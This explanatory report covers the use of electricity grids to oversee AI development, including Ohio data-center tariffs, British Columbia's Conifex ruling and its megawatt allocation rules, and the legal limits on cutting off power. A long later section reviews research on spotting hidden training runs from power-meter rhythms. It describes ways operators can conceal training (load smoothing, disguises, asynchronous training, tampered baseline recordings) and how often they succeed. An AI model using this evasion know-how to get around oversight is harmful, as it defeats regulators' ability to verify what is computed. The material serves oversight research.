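A tariff produces a signed contract that names someone responsible for the site. Under Ohio's collateral rule, a small project company can rely on a wealthy sponsor's credit only if the sponsor also signs, so the contract may name the technology company that a Texas application would leave hidden. But if the sponsor is an investment fund or a landlord, the AI developer may still not appear in the contract.

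The contract also limits how much power a site can draw from the grid, and therefore how many chips it can run on that power. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 100 megawatts supports about 67,000 chips. Under the Ohio settlement, if a site exceeds its contracted capacity by more than one megawatt, AEP Ohio can ask the commission for permission to suspend service. A customer may transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data center, but only through the utility and without payment, so a regulator with access to the utility's records could trace the transfer. The limit doesn't cover power the site generates itself, and as chips improve over a 12-year contract, the same capacity will support more computing.

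Utilities can also require customers to accept interruptions as a condition of service. AEP Ohio's original application would have required data centers to join an emergency program for reducing demand. We Energies' 2025 plan let it curtail power to very large customers when the grid was under stress, a Microsoft spokesperson told Wisconsin Public Radio. These conditions address electricity shortages, and none of the three tariffs limits what a customer may compute, unlike British Columbia's rules, which ration power by type of computing.

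Ohio's minimum payment slightly discourages customers from choosing to reduce or suspend their power use, because they owe it either way. An AI company that paused a 100-megawatt site for six months on safety grounds would still owe about $5 million in demand charges. But the lost computing would be worth more than $580 million, so the tariff would hardly affect the decision to pause.

A state commission could try to add questions about AI to the contract. The general terms in AEP Ohio's (2026) tariff book for September already let the utility ask any customer for written specifications of its electrical equipment before service begins. The utility could probably use that clause to ask what kind of servers a site will run. The settlement also contains "foreign adversary provisions", which suggests that a tariff can include conditions unrelated to the cost of wires. A requirement to test AI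 models for safety would be much harder to defend, as in the Texas audit, because whether a model has been tested doesn't affect how hard it is to supply with power.

### The price of staying on the grid

Strict terms give developers a reason to generate their own power, especially before they sign a contract. A developer that plans its generators from the start can request a smaller connection. Once a customer has contracted for 100 megawatts, installing 50 megawatts of its own generators reduces its energy purchases but not its 82.5-megawatt minimum.

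A site that needs 100 megawatts could build 60 of its own and contract for the other 40. Its minimum billed demand would fall to 27.75 megawatts, and its minimum demand charge would fall from $825,000 to $277,500 a month, saving about $6.6 million a year. If a gas plant costs $2,000 per kilowatt, the generators would cost $120 million, and the saving on minimum charges would take 18 years to repay them. A developer who can't raise $39.6 million in collateral would also struggle to finance a power plant.

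Delay is a much stronger reason to leave the grid. AEP Ohio's pause lasted 28 months. A developer with chips ready to install could have used 60 megawatts of generators to produce computing worth about $1.9 million a day, enough to cover the price of the generators in about two months. A tariff that clears speculative projects out of the queue may shorten the wait for other projects, and so keep more data centers on the grid than its charges drive away.

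## British Columbia: rationing grid power by type of computing

The Canadian province of British Columbia decides who may connect to its grid partly by what the customer's computers do. In December 2022 it stopped connecting new cryptocurrency mines, and since February 2026 it has made AI and other data centers compete for a fixed number of megawatts. Sawmills, metal mines and gas plants face neither restriction. A company that wanted to mine cryptocurrency challenged the 2022 policy in court and lost, and the judges explained when electricity law allows a utility to treat one kind of computing differently.

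### The pause on cryptocurrency mining

BC Hydro, a province-owned utility, supplies about 95% of British Columbia's electricity, mostly from dams. In 2022 it received an unprecedented number of requests from cryptocurrency miners. Supplying them all would have taken about 16 million megawatt-hours a year, enough for 1.5 million homes. BC Hydro's long-term plan had not allowed for this, and the utility told the government that the new demand could raise rates for everyone.

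On December 21, 2022, the provincial cabinet ordered the British Columbia Utilities Commission, which regulates BC Hydro, to suspend for 18 months BC Hydro's duty to connect new cryptocurrency mines. The commission complied a week later. The order applied to new and pending projects, not to mines that already had power. It named four projects. Two belonged to Conifex Timber, a forestry company that planned a 150-megawatt computing site at Salmon Valley and another at Ashton Creek. BC Hydro removed both from its queue.

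Conifex asked the courts to strike down the order. A judge refused in February 2024, and three judges of the Court of Appeal for British Columbia unanimously upheld that decision on March 3, 2025, in *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)* (2025).

By then the legislature had given the cabinet express power to regulate electricity service for cryptocurrency mining, and in June 2024 the cabinet had used it to extend the pause by 18 months. In May 2024 Conifex had told BC Hydro that its two sites would serve AI customers instead, and argued that its requests should go ahead unchanged. The sites would have drawn the same 300 megawatts, but a ban on mining would no longer have applied to them. The appeal judges left the commission to decide whether Conifex could regain its place in the queue.

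### How the court reasoned

Conifex's case started from the duty to serve. A utility has a monopoly in its area and in return must supply everyone there on fair terms, which lawyers call the regulatory compact. In British Columbia, the Utilities Commission Act requires a utility to supply any premises within 200 meters of its lines on request, and to serve customers "without undue discrimination". The commission can release a utility from the duty to serve for proper cause, after a hearing.

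Section 3 of the Act lets the cabinet direct the commission to use any of its powers, and the commission must obey despite almost any other provision. Conifex replied that the commission had no power to approve undue discrimination, so the cabinet could not order it to. The judges therefore had to consider what makes discrimination "undue".

Under the Act, the comparison is between customers in "substantially similar" circumstances. In earlier rulings, the commission had distinguished a customer's personal characteristics from the way the customer uses electricity. In 2015 it approved a special rate for ships plugging in at port because their power use had distinctive features. In 2017 it refused to create a cheaper rate for people on low incomes because poverty is a personal characteristic. From these rulings and older case law, the court concluded that a utility may treat a group of customers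 differently if the group uses electricity in a distinctive way that affects costs or the wider economy.

The judges then asked whether cryptocurrency mines fit that description. Mines run almost continuously, and Conifex's two sites would have used about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, more than twice as much as BC Hydro's largest customer site. Conifex argued that other customers would lose nothing, because under BC Hydro's tariff it would pay for its own connection and receive power only when the utility could supply it. The court said this assumed an unlimited supply of electricity. Paying for a substation doesn't prevent a large new customer from using up cheap hydropower and forcing the utility to buy or build something more expensive.

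The court also gave an alternative reason for its decision, which leaves the government much more freedom. Even if the cabinet had ordered undue discrimination, the order could stand, because section 3 lets the cabinet act on policy grounds that the commission may not consider. The only limit is that the order must fit the broad aims of the Act, which the judges described in terms of meeting the public's energy needs. The court also said the cabinet did not have to allow a hearing first, because the commission had to obey the order anyway and a hearing would have been pointless.

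The court decided only whether the cabinet's reading of the law was reasonable, not whether it was the best one, so a court applying a stricter test might have ruled differently. The trial judge had said that a permanent ban, as opposed to a pause, would need new legislation.

The finding about electricity use would apply equally to AI data centers, which also draw a lot of power around the clock. But a utility could not use it to justify favoring AI over mining, or a careful AI company over a reckless one, if their demand looks the same.

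### The 2025 law and the contest for megawatts

In October 2025 the province proposed a bill to replace first-come, first-served grid connections with priority for natural resource and manufacturing projects, according to NanaimoNewsNOW's *British Columbia proposes new power rules for AI, data centres* (2025). It would also make the cryptocurrency ban permanent, according to RED FM's *British Columbia unveils proposed new energy regulations for AI and data centres* (2025). The bill became law on November 27.

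The province's reasons went well beyond how data centers use electricity. The Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* (2026) argues that AI, data centers and hydrogen exports bring limited benefits to residents compared with electrifying mining, oil and gas. A commission applying the test from the Conifex case might have struggled to justify that preference, but the legislature could simply enact it.

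The Government of British Columbia's *Data Centre Facility and Hydrogen Production Facility Power Supply Regulation* (2026) sets the megawatt limits and applies to requests of 10 megawatts or more.

| Type of site | Definition | New grid power, February 2026 to January 2028 | Following year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI data center | At least 10% of its electricity goes to AI computing, related data storage, or the equipment that supports them | 300 MW, plus whatever conventional data centers leave unused | 150 MW, plus whatever conventional data centers leave unused |
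| Conventional data center | Any other data center whose primary purpose is storing or processing data | 100 MW | 50 MW |
| Cryptocurrency mine | "A project to mine cryptocurrency" | Cannot compete | Cannot compete |

These are small amounts. The 300-megawatt data center in the earlier examples would need the entire AI allowance for two years, and it could not apply because no single request may exceed 145 megawatts. Conifex's two sites would each have exceeded that limit by 5 megawatts. In neighboring Alberta, the grid operator gave a single project 970 megawatts, according to *Data centre regulation in British Columbia* (2026), a summary by the law firm BLG.

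BC Hydro (2026) set the terms of the first contest. An applicant must agree to pay at least 10% above the normal rate. It must also accept unpaid curtailment at 24 hours' notice, of at least a tenth of its load for at least 144 hours a year. At that minimum, a site would give up only about 0.16% of the electricity it could use in a year. BC Hydro awards more points to applicants that offer a higher price or deeper cuts. It scores the applications that meet the minimum terms as follows:

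| Criterion | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Cost and benefit to BC Hydro, including price and curtailment | 30% |
| Data sovereignty: where the applicant is incorporated, how far foreigners control it, and how it protects data from disclosure abroad | 30% |
| Jobs, training and other economic benefits | 20% |
| Environmental effects | 10% |
| Benefits and impacts for First Nations | 10% |

Data sovereignty is weighted heavily enough that the owner's nationality can matter as much as the price. None of the criteria concerns AI safety, and BC Hydro cannot add a safety criterion unless the cabinet changes the regulation, which limits the utility to a fixed list.

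Applications closed on March 9, 2026. BC Hydro's *Emerging industries connections* gave mid-September as the target for telling applicants the result, but whether the utility has made any awards is unconfirmed. Winners gain only the right to enter or stay in the connection queue, so none would receive power immediately.

Other provinces have introduced their own controls. *Four provinces set different rules for data centres* (Friesen, 2026) compares British Columbia's approach with those of Alberta, Quebec and Ontario. In November, New Brunswick announced a five-point test for data centers, including those already under review (Kervin, 2026, *New Brunswick to put proposed data centres through five-point test*).

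### Checking what a site computes

BC Hydro relies mainly on what applicants tell it. Its *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026) says they must declare the purpose of their data center when they apply, even if they don't yet know who will use it. If a building combines an AI data center with a vertical farm, the applicant works out how much of the power goes to each.

The 10% test would be hard to check. A 100-megawatt data center that says it uses 9 megawatts for AI and the rest for ordinary web hosting counts as conventional. If it later replaces a megawatt of hosting equipment with AI chips, it becomes an AI data center. The utility's meter would record 100 megawatts in both cases, so BC Hydro would need the operator's records or an inspection to see the difference. The regulation doesn't define artificial intelligence, so whether older kinds of software count is open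 to argument. It also doesn't separate training from inference.

The application rules let BC Hydro inspect an applicant's facilities while it evaluates a bid, but many of the sites don't exist yet at that stage. Applicants must also report major changes, but only until BC Hydro picks the winners. The utility expects later supply agreements to hold winners to their commitments, possibly with money at stake. Those agreements would be the natural place to require audits of running sites.

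An existing customer can also have to compete for power if it changes what the power is used for. If a company buys a closed paper mill with a 50-megawatt connection and turns it into a data center, it must compete for power that the mill already had. BC Hydro's terms cover "any change in end use" at an existing facility, which seems to include a conventional data center that switches to AI. But the regulation doesn't mention a change of use, so an owner might dispute BC Hydro's reading of it. In Texas, by contrast, a data center can replace its web servers with AI chips without asking anyone.

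Sites below 10 megawatts are exempt, and BC Hydro adds up the phases of a single project to stop developers from splitting it to qualify. But a company can make separate requests for separate sites. Five data centers of 9 megawatts each could together hold about 30,000 AI chips without entering the contest. The regulation does block another workaround by forbidding BC Hydro from giving a smaller utility extra power to resell to a large data center or a cryptocurrency mine.

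### Could a US utility cut off a company that broke an AI safety rule?

Suppose a US state required an outside safety test before anyone trained a very large AI model, and a company began training at a 300-megawatt site without the test. The company has paid its electricity bills, and its equipment meets every technical standard. Under the laws that now govern most US utilities, neither the utility nor the state commission could cut off the company's power for breaking the AI rule.

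The utility would have a duty to serve, which US law also imposes. It can disconnect a customer on the grounds in its tariff, typically ones such as unpaid bills, meter tampering and dangerous wiring. Conifex cited an old Canadian case that is close to the AI example. The city of Cornwall, Ontario, cut off the water to a plant that processed animal waste because the public objected to its fumes. The fumes may well have been a real problem, but in 1951 a court held the disconnection invalid because the law allowed the city to disconnect customers only for unpaid water bills.

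The ban on undue discrimination would be a second obstacle. The law differs by US state, but regulators usually look for a difference in cost, service, or risk to other customers, and a missing safety test is none of these.

A commission might say it was acting in the public interest. The US Supreme Court read that phrase narrowly in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), after civil rights groups had asked FERC's predecessor to forbid discriminatory hiring by the companies it regulated. The court held that the agency's duty to serve the public interest referred to plentiful energy at reasonable prices, not the general welfare, so the agency could act on discriminatory hiring only so far as it affected the rates customers paid. State commissions work under their own statutes, some of them broader, but the same reasoning would be a serious problem for a commission that tried to enforce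 AI safety rules.

British Columbia's cabinet has more discretion than a US commission because it can direct the regulator. But the court tied that power to energy policy, so an order based purely on AI safety would be open to challenge. BC Hydro's application rules let it reject bidders for unlawful or unethical conduct, but mainly to protect the bidding process and the utility itself.

### What a legislature would have to enact

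A state legislature could remove most of these obstacles by statute, and Congress has already passed a similar law for telephone companies. The Wire Act of 1961 requires a telephone company to cut off a line when a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that someone is using the line for illegal gambling. The customer gets reasonable notice and can ask a court to restore the service, and nobody can sue the company for complying.

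An AI law on this model would need to name the agency that decides whether a company has broken a rule, and say which violations justify a cutoff. It would have to release the utility from its duty to serve and protect it from lawsuits. The customer would need a hearing, before the cutoff except in an emergency, and a clear way to get the power back. The law should also deal with sites where the utility's customer is a landlord, because the company that broke the rule might be one of several tenants. As in Texas, the cutoff order would also have to cover on-site generators.

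Refusing a new connection would be easier to defend than cutting an existing one, because a refusal doesn't shut down anyone's servers. British Columbia's pause didn't take power from cryptocurrency miners who already had it. A legislature could start by making compliance with AI law a condition of new large connections.

### Whether it would be a good idea

The main argument for such a law is that cutting a company's power doesn't require its cooperation. A company may decide that a fine is worth paying, and it can keep training while it appeals. A large site without backup power would lose millions of dollars of computing a day. The state also grants utilities their monopolies, so it can reasonably forbid them to supply an illegal activity.

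Opponents can reply that courts already have a more precise remedy. A judge can order a company to stop one training run without stopping anything else at the site, and executives who ignore the order risk fines or jail. Cutting the power would also stop the other tenants' work. It would help most in the rare case where a company defied a court, or where waiting for a court to act would be too dangerous.

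The more serious objection is political misuse. A government that could turn off an AI company's electricity might use the threat to punish the company because its chatbot criticized the governor, or to favor a rival that had donated to a campaign. The Conifex case does little to ease this concern. The commission carried out the cabinet's order within a week and without a hearing, and the judges said it was not their role to examine the political or even partisan considerations behind it. Norton Rose Fulbright's *BC Supreme Court upholds temporary freeze on cryptocurrency interconnections*, a law firm's commentary on the 2024 ruling, notes that the province's cabinet often intervenes in the commission's work this way, at times controversially. The governor of Texas has already threatened to deny grid connections to data centers that failed to comply with his audit.

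US officials have also used electricity to enforce rules unrelated to the grid. In August 2020 the mayor of Los Angeles, Eric Garcetti, had the city's utility cut off power to a rented house in the Hollywood Hills where large parties kept breaking pandemic rules. An elected official, not a court, made that decision, though many people probably thought the tenants deserved it.

A legislature could reduce the danger by having a judge decide, based on evidence from an independent agency, and by giving the governor and the utility no say. That would slow the decision, but a 100-day training run leaves time for an urgent hearing.

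## Telling training from other work at a known data center's power meter

An AI company might tell a regulator that one of its data centers only runs finished models for users (inference) and trains nothing large. Checking that claim is easier than searching the grid for hidden sites, because the regulator knows where the building is and what it is supposed to be running. As with the invented filing earlier, annual electricity totals cannot show whether the claim is true. Readings taken several times a second might, because a large training run makes a site's power demand rise and fall regularly.

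### Why training has a rhythm

A large training run splits its work among tens of thousands of chips. In each iteration, every chip processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange and combine these results so that every copy of the model stays identical. No chip can start the next iteration until the exchange is finished. Chips run near full power while they compute and close to idle power while they communicate, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI racks, reports that an H100's power drops by about 80% almost instantly when it switches from computing to communicating.

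All the chips do this together, so the site's power demand rises and falls with them. The cycle repeats about once a second, or at about 1 hertz (Hz), a rate called the run's iteration cadence. Published measurements suggest that a whole cluster draws about 30% less power during the exchange. At a 300-megawatt site devoted to one training run, that could mean a swing of up to 90 megawatts every second.

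Inference also uses thousands of chips, but separate groups of servers answer separate users. Requests arrive at irregular times, and a server adds and drops them at every step of its work. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that inference may synchronize fewer servers, which makes the swings smaller. Suppose 10,000 servers each vary by 1 kilowatt. The site's demand swings by 10 megawatts if they move together, but typically by only about 100 kilowatts if they vary independently. In the independent case, most of the changes cancel out, so the typical swing grows only with the square root of the number of servers.

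### Simulating an honest site and a dishonest one

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether an outsider could find this rhythm with a meter on a data center's power supply. Under their null hypothesis, the site does what its operator declared, and inference accounts for 90% of the peak AI load. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt existing models, share the rest. Under the alternative, one large training run replaces the inference. The small jobs appear in both cases, so the detector has to find the large run's rhythm among weaker ones.

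Companies keep detailed power measurements from large AI sites private, so the researchers simulated them. For training, they used the model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). In this model, each run repeats its iterations at a rate between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. The chips compute for 55 to 80% of each iteration and draw about 30% less power for the rest. Iteration length also varies randomly by about 10%.

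Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift in cadence to this model. An iteration can't finish until the slowest chip does, so one overheating processor or congested network link can slow a whole run for tens of seconds to hours. In the simulations, the cadence drifts around its starting value with a standard deviation of up to 1.5 Hz.

Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so the researchers built one. The model has a steady load at half of peak power, plus large irregular fluctuations and a brief pulse whenever a server reads a new prompt. They deliberately made inference noisy, with more total variation than training in the frequency range the detector searches, but the variation is spread over the whole range instead of concentrated at one frequency.

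### Following a rhythm that drifts

The detector examines five minutes of readings at a time. It cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency within each frame. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The grid has 23 frequency steps between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, each one-sixteenth of a hertz wide. A training run appears as a bright line that drifts up and down in frequency, while inference appears as scattered speckles.

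The detector scores each cell by dividing the strength of its variation by the median for that frame and taking the natural logarithm. A cell at the median scores 0, and one 20 times as strong scores about 3.0. Dividing by the median prevents a general change in the site's demand from looking like a rhythm.

The detector then looks for the best path across the grid, using one cell from each frame. A path earns the scores of its cells and loses 1 point for every frequency step it moves between frames:

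V = (sum of cell scores − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

Suppose a run's cadence moves from 0.875 Hz in one frame to 0.9375 Hz in the next, and its cell is 20 times the median both times. In the second frame, a path that follows the line scores 3.0 − 1 = 2.0 points. A path that stays at 0.875 Hz, where the variation has fallen to twice the median, scores 0.7, so the best path follows the line. With inference, the next bright cell might be eight steps away, and a random fluctuation is almost never strong enough to offset the 8-point penalty. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path without checking all 23³⁶ possibilities. Sonar engineers and physicists searching for gravitational waves use the same approach to track faint tones that drift.

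The detector finds a best path even in pure noise, so it needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set it at about 0.91, the score that only 1% of the simulated honest traces exceed. In one example, an inference trace scored 0.73 and raised no alarm.

With 200 simulated traces of each kind at each level of drift, the detector caught every unconcealed training run when the drift was 0.4 Hz or less. It caught 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A conventional test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. An idealized test that used the exact average spectrum of both kinds of trace, which no real inspector would have, caught every run. The detector's rate was therefore at most four percentage points below the ideal.

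### The meter this requires

Most meters report an average over some period, and averaging hides fast changes. If a meter averages over τ seconds, it multiplies the size of a smooth swing of frequency f by

|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

The table applies this formula to a 90-megawatt swing at 1 Hz.

| Averaging time | Share of the swing left | Swing in the readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 seconds | 98% | 89 MW |
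| 0.25 seconds | 90% | 81 MW |
| 0.5 seconds | 64% | 57 MW |
| 1 second | 0% | 0 MW |
| 15 minutes, a common billing interval | 0% | 0 MW |

A one-second average contains one full cycle of a 1 Hz swing, so the high and low halves cancel. A cadence slightly above or below 1 Hz would not cancel perfectly, but averaging over 15 minutes would leave at most about 0.035% of the swing, or 32 kilowatts out of 90 megawatts. One reading every 15 minutes could not reveal a one-second rhythm in any case, so billing data is useless for detecting it, however long an inspector collects it.

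The meter must also report at least twice per cycle of a rhythm to show it at its true frequency. With fewer readings, the rhythm shows up as a false, slower rhythm or disappears. In the simulations, the detector worked well with two or more readings a second. With one reading a second it caught 33% of runs, and with one every two seconds it did no better than chance. Some meters filter out false rhythms before they report, and these would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range. With frequent readings, averaging over half a second still allowed 94% detection, but averaging over a full second cut it to 32%.

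Utilities already own instruments that meet these requirements. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Department of Energy, compares the main kinds. In the table, SCADA is the system that sends routine readings to a control room, and a point-on-wave recorder samples the voltage and current waveforms directly.

| Instrument | Typical reporting rate | Suitable for a one-second rhythm? |
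| --- | --- | --- |
| SCADA | Every 1 to 5 seconds | Poor at best |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30, 60 or 120 times a second | Yes |
| Point-on-wave recorder | Thousands of samples a second | Yes, with far more data than necessary |

Phasor units, which the Southwest Power Pool already requires at large loads, record a 1 Hz swing at its full size. They are less reliable for faster swings. In one of the study's simulations, a phasor unit's filter removed about 80% of a 20 Hz swing. In October 2024, a phasor unit at a large cryptocurrency mine in Texas recorded a 25-megawatt swing at 7.5 Hz, but a higher-resolution recorder there showed that the swing was actually 50 megawatts at about 23 Hz.

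Grid engineers care about the fast swings because these can damage the shafts of nearby generators. *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026), a summary by a program manager at the department, recommends combining both instruments so that utilities do not have to transmit and store full waveforms continuously. An inspector looking only for the main training rhythm could use the phasor data alone.

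### From three false alarms a day to a usable test

A day has 288 five-minute windows. If 1% of them produce a false alarm, an honest site will set off the detector about three times a day, or more than a thousand times a year. An inspector responsible for 100 honest sites would get nearly 300 false alarms a day. That is too many to investigate, and a regulator shouldn't cut off a company's power because of a single alarm.

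Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows from honest sites. If a share p of the simulated windows score at least as high, the window gets an evidence value of 1/(2√p). The test multiplies these values as the windows arrive and raises an alarm once the product passes 1,000.

A window that outscores all 5,000 honest windows contributes a factor of about 35. Two such windows multiply to about 1,250, so an obvious training run would set off the alarm after ten minutes. A window from the middle of the honest range contributes a factor of only 0.7, which lowers the product. By design, no more than one honest site in 1,000 should ever trigger the alarm, however long the inspector watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

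The guarantee holds only if false alarms are independent. At a real site, harmless equipment might produce a steady rhythm for weeks, and evidence would build up against an innocent operator. An inspector would need to set the threshold using recordings made at that site when nobody was training there.

### What it costs to hide a run

The researchers also tested eight strategies an operator might use to hide training from the meter. In the main comparison, the detector still caught at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 versions they tried. In a further test, the strongest strategy they found hid up to 73% of windows.

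A large training run lasts for weeks or months, so hiding it in most windows is not enough. The researchers simulated 200 day-long runs that used the strongest strategy. The combined test caught 44% of them within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching longer would not help much with the rest, because the evidence did not grow in 25 of the 200 runs. An operator who used this strategy would therefore have roughly a one-in-eight chance of staying hidden, at least from this test.

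The strategy made training less efficient, though it did not slow the chips. In experiments with a small language model, the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality. A related strategy needed 267% more, and the test caught every run that used it within six hours. Using 93% more computing would lengthen the 100-day run in the earlier examples to 193 days and add about $890 million to its cost. Many companies would find the three-month delay harder to accept than the extra cost.

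These figures come from a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading one, trained on a single dataset. When the researchers adjusted the training settings in the operator's favor, the 93% penalty fell to 81%. They searched only a limited number of strategies, and a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would search much harder, so the real penalty could be lower than this first estimate.

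### Measurements on real hardware

The best public recordings from a whole site come from Dominion, the Virginia utility. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, analyzed about a year of phasor data from a 100-megawatt data center. In July 2025, after a nearby power line went out of service, engineers noticed regular swings of 10 to 15 megawatts and suspected that the grid had become unstable. The longer record showed that the swings had begun before the outage and came from the data center's normal operation.

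The rhythm also changed, from about 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 to 0.4 Hz about a year later. The most common value was 0.2 Hz, or one cycle every five seconds. Each pattern lasted at least several days.

These recordings support an important assumption in the simulations, that a rhythm from the servers can reach the utility's instruments. They also show that the detector's search range may be too narrow. It starts at 0.3 Hz, so it could detect a 0.2 Hz rhythm only through a weaker signal at a multiple of that frequency, such as 0.4 Hz. Choukse and colleagues likewise found that the swings from a real training job were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz. An inspector could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. Because Mishra and colleagues don't say what the data center was computing, their recordings cannot show how often the detector would be right.

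That information is available in experiments on single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

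They then tried four disguises, testing the software on each one after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised the last figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%, which would stretch a 100-day run to between 139 and 326 days. This is independent evidence that hiding training can slow it substantially, although it comes from a much more intrusive kind of meter.

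Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach on the same type of chip. The software learns only what the chip's current looks like during permitted work, rather than during training, and raises an alarm when the current departs from that pattern. In the test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

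Even at that low rate, monitors on all 200,000 chips at a 300-megawatt site would raise more than 22,000 false alarms an hour. Monitoring 100 randomly chosen chips would still produce about 11 an hour, so the inspector would again have to combine evidence over time. The method also depends on complete, unfalsified recordings of the permitted work. With one faulty set of recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector would have to supervise the recordings closely and test the monitor regularly with known training.

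Neither experiment shows what a meter outside the building would record. A single chip has no other chips to wait for, so it lacks the strong, regular power swings of a large training run. When Kimpson and colleagues measured one A100, an older Nvidia chip, its power varied by only a few watts out of 370 with each iteration. They plan to test a group of chips with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment.

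### Rhythms that are not training

The detector looks for a regular cycle in power use, but activities other than training can also produce one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five kinds of load that do not train a model, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, inference requests that arrive in regular bursts, and a power controller switching back and forth. They gave the inspector more elaborate tests than the path score alone, but every test classed each of the five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

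Some ordinary AI work might also be mistaken for training. For example, a company that runs a finished model over millions of stored documents may process them in large, regular batches, which could produce a power pattern similar to that of training. Gravitational-wave physicists keep a list of the tones their own instruments produce so that they don't mistake them for signals. An inspector could make a similar list for each data center, but would need access to the equipment.

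A recording at the grid connection may also not show why a data center's power draw changed. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), a review of 160 documents, points out that a drop in computing and a switch to backup power can look identical at that point. If a suspicious rhythm in the power draw stopped on the day an inspector asked about it, the meter might not show whether the company had stopped training or started its generators.

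Training could also be mistaken for other work. None of the simulated runs used reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference. The rhythm in its power draw may be slower or weaker, or may come and go as it alternates between generating answers and updating the model.

If the rules allow some training at the site, up to a limit, the detector would find the permitted runs but could not tell whether they were too large. Total energy use is a poor measure of their size if the operator is trying to cheat. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements of A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing an accurate energy record would fail to rule out. In the worst case it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so the record set no useful limit. Under a more realistic schedule it was still at least 41%, and it fell to about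 6% only when the inspector had much greater powers, such as rerunning the declared work under observed conditions. The earlier estimate of a site's training from its annual filing therefore works only if the operator is honest.

An alarm would therefore be a good reason to demand an explanation or send an inspector, but weak evidence for a penalty. If the company said it had been processing documents in batches, an inspector could check its job records and the chips themselves.

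### The grid's reasons for removing the signal

Engineers are already trying to eliminate the power swings that the detector depends on. Several grid companies have set or proposed limits:

| Company | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| ERCOT | No repeated changes of more than 10 MW within 5 seconds |
| American Transmission Company | No repeated changes of more than 25 MW within less than 5 seconds |
| Southern Company | 10 MW in any narrow band between 0.1 and 5 Hz |

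A 300-megawatt site with a 90-megawatt swing would have to remove almost 90% of that swing to meet ERCOT's limit. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, equipment that removed half of the rhythm before it reached the meter barely affected detection, but equipment that removed 90% or more near the middle of the search range reduced detection to between 45% and 63%. The comparison is rough because the simulated equipment weakened only some frequencies, but it suggests that a site following the grid rules could be much harder to monitor.

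Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to smooth the load. Software can give chips extra work during the pauses, which slows training by less than 5% but wastes electricity. Newer Nvidia chips can hold their power above a set floor. In a simulation, a floor at 90% of the chip's rated power raised energy use by 10.5%. Batteries or capacitors in the server racks can charge during the pauses and discharge while the chips compute. This wastes little energy, but the equipment costs more. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage in the racks with controls on the chips.

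Such systems can work very well. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software "completely mitigated" the power pulses from training on a very large cluster. With the rack hardware described in *EasyRider*, the load on the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds instead of suddenly dropping by 80%.

Smoothing is the most serious weakness of using power meters to detect training. The estimate that hiding training requires 93% more computing depends on training's rhythm reaching the meter. A company that smooths its power draw to satisfy its utility would pay for equipment or perhaps a tenth more energy, and would remove most of that rhythm even if it didn't intend to hide anything. An inspector could not treat a flat power record as suspicious if the grid operator required one.

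Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely. They suggest putting a second meter between the storage and the chips, where the rhythm is still present, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in the same rhythm. This is practical if one large battery serves a whole building. If every rack has its own storage, as Choukse and colleagues recommend, the inspector would need meters inside the racks, and the method would lose much of the simplicity that makes it attractive.

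Changes in training methods could also remove the rhythm. In asynchronous training, chips do not all wait for one another, so their power use need not rise and fall together. Choukse and colleagues say that existing asynchronous methods can make models less accurate or slower to learn, which is one reason large runs remain synchronized. But they ask designers to develop less synchronized methods for the sake of the grid. The detector was not designed to find asynchronous runs, and if the methods improved, leading companies might adopt them for reasons unrelated to oversight.

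### Who would own the meter

The simulations assume that the inspector chooses, installs and owns the meter, that any tampering would leave evidence, and that the operator controls everything on its own side of the meter. Readings from the data center's own management software would not meet these conditions, because the operator could alter them or replay an old recording.

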